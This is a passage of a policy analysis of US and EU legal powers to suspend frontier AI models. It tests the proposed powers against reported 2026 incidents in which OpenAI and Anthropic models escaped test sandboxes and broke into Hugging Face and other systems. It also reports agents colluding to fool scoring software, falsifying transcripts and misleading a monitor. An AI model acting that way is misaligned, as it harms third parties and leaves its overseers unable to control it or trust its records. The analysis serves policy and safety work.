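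The FRONTIER Act would restrict states from making dissolution more useful by adding it as a penalty in new AI laws. California and New York already let their attorneys general seek dissolution when another law makes a violation grounds for losing a charter. Under the bill, a state probably couldn't attach that penalty to new duties on safety testing or incident reports, but it could still attach it to a law protecting children from AI products, a subject the bill leaves to the states.

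The FRONTIER Act is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and that the House sent it to two committees the same day. It was still in committee in September. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce a new bill. The Democrats' victories in November may help them, since Trahan is a Democrat, but the new majority could want a stricter bill.

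### Anthropic's alternative

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its trigger is much like the FRONTIER Act's. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that there would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

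The main difference is that a judge would decide whether to suspend the model. The Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension, and no other federal agency or officer could order one, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who examine labs' models. In a close technical dispute, Commerce would therefore have to convince the judge that it was right, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would only have to show that it had been reasonable.

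The judge would also have to consider how much a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. New York judges often considered such harms when they refused to close businesses, and the draft would require judges to weigh them in every case.

Anthropic had sounded bolder in June, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He wrote that the release of models that fell short of high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". In an accompanying proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company called for more authority to block dangerous deployments than any bill then before Congress would have given. It also recommended fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, increasing with repeated violations.

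The June proposal set the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. It would have applied only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. It also covered the risk that AI systems would automate AI research and so speed up the other dangers. The full version, which Anthropic (2026) published as its Advanced AI Framework, would have made developers answer to an agency "with the authority to act on the results" of their tests, though an agency that has to persuade a judge has less authority than that wording suggests.

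### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill put the company's business interests above safety. He thought it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. But he thought its rules on company security were good, and that it dealt with failed containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

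One objection to Anthropic's draft from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was that evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their auditors, so some of that pressure would remain. But an auditor could lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. That gives auditors a reason to be strict, which Anthropic's draft seems to lack.

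Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would tell judges to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. This may matter less than he suggests, because a judge would first have to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Still, a judge unsure about the evidence could cite the harms the draft lists as a reason not to block the model.

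Calvin's other point seems stronger. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Today a state attorney general could ask a state court for an injunction under general law. Losing that option would be easier to defend if the federal power replacing it were quick and easy to use.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and thought courts should guard against its abuse. But he accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never use the power in an emergency.

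Cimino promised to revise the part on state laws to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the casualty and damage thresholds, which came from California law. He offered only to discuss the judge's role further.

He added that the blocking power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". This seems to conflict with a clause that bars every other agency from suspending a model. Perhaps he meant that the clause covers only suspensions based on catastrophic risk. If so, Commerce could repeat the June directive under export law, and Anthropic's draft would have the same gap as the FRONTIER Act.

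Cimino compared the draft to the Occupational Safety and Health Act, under which the Secretary of Labor asks a federal court to stop an imminent danger at work. The court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, but that order lasts at most five days. Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI policy, didn't think the comparison helped Anthropic. In his view, some AI mistakes can't be undone, so the government must be able to take a model down before arguing its case. He added that the evaluator, which the lab picks, might be the government's only source of information from inside the lab.

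After the June directive, Anthropic has good reason to fear misuse, and the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order could allow something similar. Requiring a full case before a judge would guard against this, but the model could stay online during the litigation. An immediate order followed by an outside decision within a few days, as in aviation, would largely address both concerns.

### Permits, bans and the Senate's draft

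Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a developer can train and release a model unless the government shows that it is dangerous, so uncertainty would usually favour the developer. If a licence were required, the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, and a regulator who was unsure could refuse permission.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 rejected mandatory licensing, though Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step towards a larger government role. Commerce issued the June directive ten days later. LawAI called the directive "a de facto licensing regime for frontier AI systems" and urged Congress to pass a proper framework.

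The permit system in the Ban Superintelligence Act is the closest thing in Congress to a revocable AI licence. Officials can stop a developer that needs a permit by withholding or withdrawing the permit, without having to prove that a particular disaster is close. Withdrawing it would probably be harder once customers and investors depended on the developer. Similarly, no national bank appears to have lost its charter over a money-laundering conviction.

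The only licence the FRONTIER Act would create is for auditors. The government would have to revoke an auditor's licence in certain circumstances, such as when the auditor's methods became obsolete or it lost its independence from the AI industry, but no finding would require the government to stop a developer.

In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune has worked on a separate bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Semafor reported in September 2026 that the bill was the only viable way to pass a law before 2027. The senators hadn't released the text, but Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which sounds narrower than the FRONTIER Act. Semafor also reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a stricter bill with a ban.

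The three senators were close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl report that Newsquawk (2026) relayed. If that's right, a company the bill would regulate was able to delay it. Attorneys general faced similar pressure during the trust cases, but a company can influence a bill before any enforcement begins.

Amodei (2026) has since proposed going further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation based on risk assessment, auditing, evaluators who work inside labs, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and slower frontier development. Speed limits could restrict a lab before any particular model became an imminent danger, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's October draft would do. Amodei described the proposal as an early outline, so it isn't clear who would enforce the limits or what would happen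 to a lab that broke them.

### State laws rely on penalties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are converging with international approaches on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A State Assembly committee analysis called the law "very light-touch" and said it focused on transparency. If a large developer fails to publish a safety framework, follow it or report a serious incident, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to suspend a model. A developer that published an honest framework, followed it and still built something dangerous might not have broken the law.

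An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down fully and letting the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then set up a working group whose report led to SB 53.

The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but changes negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban. The act now sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

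An attorney general may be able to do more with these laws by combining them with older ones. New York's Executive Law § 63(12) covers repeated illegal acts as well as fraud, so a lab that kept violating the RAISE Act might face an injunction under it. This would be a slow way to stop a dangerous model, because the state would have to wait for repeated violations. It would work better against a lab that persistently hid incidents than against one that had just trained an alarming model.

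### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU has gone further than any US state. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of the model, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the company or an auditor the company chose.

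The legal test is looser than in either American proposal. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before it requires a company to reduce that risk. The part of Article 93 on restricting or withdrawing a model omits those words and allows the Commission to act "where necessary and appropriate". EU judges would probably still expect strong evidence and ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

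The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. This resembles how the attorneys general of California and Delaware handled OpenAI's restructuring, except that the Commission has a clear power to act if the talks fail. If the company refuses to take a required measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it normally has to comply in the meantime.

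The Commission gained these enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be an early test of its willingness to use them. Even a full withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so a lab in San Francisco could keep training the same model and selling it to Americans.

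| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | House bill in committee | Discussion draft, partly under revision | In force | In force |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size | Failure to publish, follow or report as required | Action "necessary and appropriate" |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington | State court, if the attorney general sues | European Commission |
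| Burden of proof | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" if the developer requests a hearing | Commerce must convince the judge | Attorney general must prove a violation | Commission must justify its decision |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Presumably set by the judge | No power to suspend | No fixed limit |
| Review | In-house hearing, then limited court review of final orders | Appeal to a higher court | Ordinary appeal | EU courts |
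| Penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison if wilful | Contempt of court for disobeying the judge | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

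## Whether the tests can be met before serious harm

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during safety tests. The known damage was small, and no injuries have been reported. The incidents are therefore a good check on whether a government could stop a lab after a warning but before a disaster.

The larger incident, OpenAI's, probably would not have met the tests for dissolving a corporation or the triggers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill. A state would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken the law, and the Commerce Department would have struggled to show that a catastrophe was close.

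### What OpenAI's models did

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards reduced and in an environment meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then entered Hugging Face's. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

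The models were apparently trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents (separate running copies of a model) that were stuck on those looked for ways to fool the scoring software. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

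Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used four accounts on other companies' services. Neither company quantified the damage.

OpenAI was fairly critical of its own conduct. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening. They made repairs and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back online. OpenAI had software that could flag dangerous reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security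 team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It later called the incident a "warning shot", took the research model out of use and paused some of its training.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and disclosed a fourth incident in September. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

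- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

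Anthropic initially thought these were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless about the harm they might do. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

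### Had OpenAI done something wrong?

To dissolve OpenAI under the 1890 sugar trust test, a state would have to prove that the company had already exceeded or abused its powers. Hacking is a crime, but the main federal computer-crime law mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents.

A state would probably have to focus on the staff, who may have been negligent when they ran dangerous tests without the available monitoring and restarted them after a warning. But Hugging Face could itself sue for negligence, and under the sugar trust ruling, the state has no reason to step in when a company's misconduct affects only private parties.

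The state's case would be stronger if OpenAI had broken a statute. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI violated a law on deceptive trade practices, and California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. No court is known to have found a violation of either law.

Public injury would be easier to argue, since threatened harm is enough. An attorney general could quote OpenAI's own conclusion that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

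Delaware's § 284 requires abuse or misuse of corporate powers, and judges have usually looked for a sustained course of illegality. The attorney general could point out that the agents' misconduct lasted from May to July. OpenAI would reply that it stopped the tests once it understood what was happening, whereas the sugar trust and the Indiana hotel that ran a gambling house had made illegal activity part of their businesses.

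The attorney general would also have to find most of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week in July, and let the company redact non-public information. They did not examine the earlier problems in training or how OpenAI investigated the incident. A state would need its own access to staff and records to prove what managers knew and when.

### How the federal bills would have applied

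The FRONTIER Act does not require wrongdoing, and much of its definition of catastrophic risk fits the incident. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. It wouldn't matter that OpenAI had kept the main model internal, because the U.S. House text covers a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment".

The Secretary of Commerce would have difficulty showing the required scale of risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary could argue that the agents might next have attacked a hospital or a power company. That is possible, but the agents went after Hugging Face because it might help them pass a test.

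The risk must also be present or impending. OpenAI had deactivated the research model by 28 July, so an order against it would have prevented little. The Secretary might have done better to seek a narrower order forbidding similar tests until OpenAI had working monitors.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to convince a federal judge of a similar risk. According to Hashim, the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had said. Critics dislike the draft's instruction that judges weigh the harm of blocking a model, but it might have helped the government here, because blocking an internal research model would not inconvenience any customers.

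The table applies each test to the published facts as if the test had been in force in July 2026. It does not predict how any court or official would rule.

| Test | Must a wrong be complete? | Must harm have occurred? | What evidence would suffice, and who must produce it | OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar trust test | Yes | No, if the wrong threatens the public | The state must prove a serious breach that tends to injure the public | Probably not met, because the threat is arguable but no breach of law has been proved |
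| Delaware § 284 | Yes, and judges usually look for a sustained course | The section doesn't mention harm | Delaware's attorney general must prove abuse or misuse, ideally through repeated violations | Probably not met, because OpenAI stopped the tests and illegality was not part of its business |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | The Secretary must show a present or impending risk on the bill's scale | Probably not met, because the conduct fits but the scale is speculative and the main model was soon offline |
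| Anthropic's draft | No | No | Commerce must convince a judge who owes it no deference | Probably not met, for the same reasons and with a higher standard of proof |

Anthropic's incidents would be harder cases still. They did less damage, and each involved a single agent working alone.

Another House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, lists the bill's triggers, which include 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damage, a model trying to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown, and other loss-of-control scenarios. The last of these would probably cover the OpenAI incident in July without requiring an estimate of future deaths.

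### Inferring a disaster from smaller events

A law that allows action on threatened harm can still be very hard to use before a disaster, because someone has to conclude from events in which nobody was hurt that a far larger loss is coming. Bank regulators can check a bank's capital ratio, but AI has no comparable measure.

Evaluations are the most obvious substitute for evidence of actual harm, but their results depend heavily on how a lab sets them up. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. In a dispute over an order, the Secretary could accurately cite the higher figure and the company the lower one.

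Anthropic had similar trouble when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Its ordinary pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it considers building tests that represent real behaviour an open research problem.

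Evaluations are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it will do. Evidence of capability may be enough if a released model could help people build a biological weapon, because one of its many users might try. It is much weaker when the danger depends on how the model itself behaves.

Near misses at least show how models behave outside a laboratory. In the OpenAI incident, the agents got back online within days of the company's repairs, which is probably the most persuasive fact about the case. Waymo's cars likewise kept entering construction zones after the company tried to fix the problem, and this helped California justify its freeway ban. An official who had known the facts on 8 July could have shown that another break-in was likely, but not that it would cause $1 billion in damage.

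A longer list of near misses doesn't settle the matter either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. None is known to have come close to the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. If each case independently had a 1% chance of turning into a catastrophe, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 44 cases would be 0.99^44, or about 64%. The record is therefore consistent with both a 1% risk per case, which would be alarming if such cases kept happening, and a negligible one. That uncertainty favours the developer, because the Secretary has the burden of justifying an order at the hearing.

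Deception is the hardest to interpret. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool scoring software, not people. Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors when the company later tested the monitor on the transcript, although Mythos 5 wasn't hiding its actions.

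Behaviour like this mainly weakens a lab's evidence that its model is safe. That would matter a great deal under the standard the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used at Peach Bottom, where the Commission had to find only that it lacked reasonable assurance of safe operation. If the Secretary instead had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, unreliable records could make that harder.

None of these alone would usually prove an impending catastrophe. The strongest case would combine a capability that could clearly kill many people, a real incident that recurred after a fix, and a lab that was still running the model. OpenAI's situation on 8 July had the second and third, and whether it had the first is debatable.

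### Seeing small incidents but acting only on large ones

The OpenAI incident fits the complaint that, under the FRONTIER Act, officials would see many small incidents but could act only on large ones. OpenAI would have had to report its loss of control, but the Secretary could probably have done little in response.

The reports would still have some value, because a series of them could show that a lab's fixes kept failing, which would make a later order easier to defend. But this assumes there will be more warnings before a disaster. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal view, but if it's right, a disaster could happen before stronger evidence is available.

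Some lawmakers want to narrow this gap. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the incident Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was seeking new provisions on containing models.

One option in Anthropic's June framework would instead let an agency act when a developer had not completed a required evaluation, or when the evaluator had not had enough time or access. The agency might have to sue, but in an emergency it could impose a temporary remedy that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Officials would not need to forecast a disaster to check whether an evaluation had taken place. But one safeguard Anthropic listed would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so a developer that completed its paperwork and passed its evaluation could keep running a model that officials considered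 dangerous.

### The case against acting on weak evidence

Making these powers easier to use would have serious drawbacks. Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone could download. An order issued that day might have targeted the wrong company. Anthropic took about six weeks to change its mind about its own models, even with complete access to their records.

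Even fairly good judgement would produce many mistaken orders if catastrophes are rare. Suppose officials receive 1,000 alarming reports, of which 20 precede a catastrophe. If they recognise 90% of the real dangers and wrongly act on 10% of the other reports, they will issue 18 justified orders and 98 mistaken ones, so about 84% of their orders will be mistaken.

Those errors could be expensive. A lab earning $10 billion a year would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue if an order took all its models offline for 45 days. If each of the 116 orders cost that much and together they prevented all 18 catastrophes, the policy would break even only if each catastrophe would have caused about $8 billion in damage. These numbers are invented, and revenue is a crude measure of what users lose. But on these numbers, preventing a catastrophe just over the bill's $1 billion threshold might not justify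 suspending a whole company on doubtful evidence.

Some of the lost services would be useful in an emergency. Hugging Face used AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, which took hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company switched to an open-weight model. Suspending a leading model could leave other defenders looking for a replacement in the middle of an attack.

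Acting on weak evidence also makes political misuse harder to detect. The June 2026 directive took two models offline without a published standard, while the administration was in a dispute with their developer. If officials need only suspect danger, a company will find it very hard to prove they had another motive. Foreign customers may worry too. Rep. Lieu's office cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch" after the restrictions.

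Finally, labs might look less carefully for problems. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. A lab that could lose its main product over such a discovery would have a reason not to search. A reporting duty can't fully solve this, because a lab can't report an incident it hasn't found.

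These are strong arguments against withdrawing a widely used model because of one ambiguous incident. They are much weaker against a brief order to stop an internal test, because no customer would lose access and the lab could resume after adding safeguards. OpenAI voluntarily accepted similar delays in July. More disruptive orders should probably require more evidence, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same trigger for a narrow restriction as for a full suspension.

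### How much models change during a case

New York's attempt to dissolve the National Rifle Association failed after about 19 months. AI models could change greatly in that time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

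If that trend held for 19 months, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(19/3.6), or about 39. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so their successors would reach about 1,050 hours, roughly half a year of full-time work. The trend may not last, and if the doubling time were seven months, the increase would be between six- and sevenfold. A longer time horizon doesn't make a model more dangerous by the same factor.

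A state that sued over one model would probably not reach judgment until the lab was running much more capable ones. The state's experts would have to keep testing new models, and the lab could argue at each stage that it had fixed the old problems.

A 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would largely avoid this. On METR's trend, time horizons would grow by about a third in that time. If one 90-day final order followed, they would grow to about 2.4 times their starting length.

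The shorter timetable would instead leave less time for the investigation. If the Secretary had issued an order on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's public disclosure, and OpenAI had immediately requested a hearing, the Secretary would have had to decide by 20 August, six days before OpenAI published its full technical report.

Detection took even longer. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and the alert that exposed the wider problem came 54 days later. A provisional order could have started and expired in that time, but nobody in government knew there was anything to stop.
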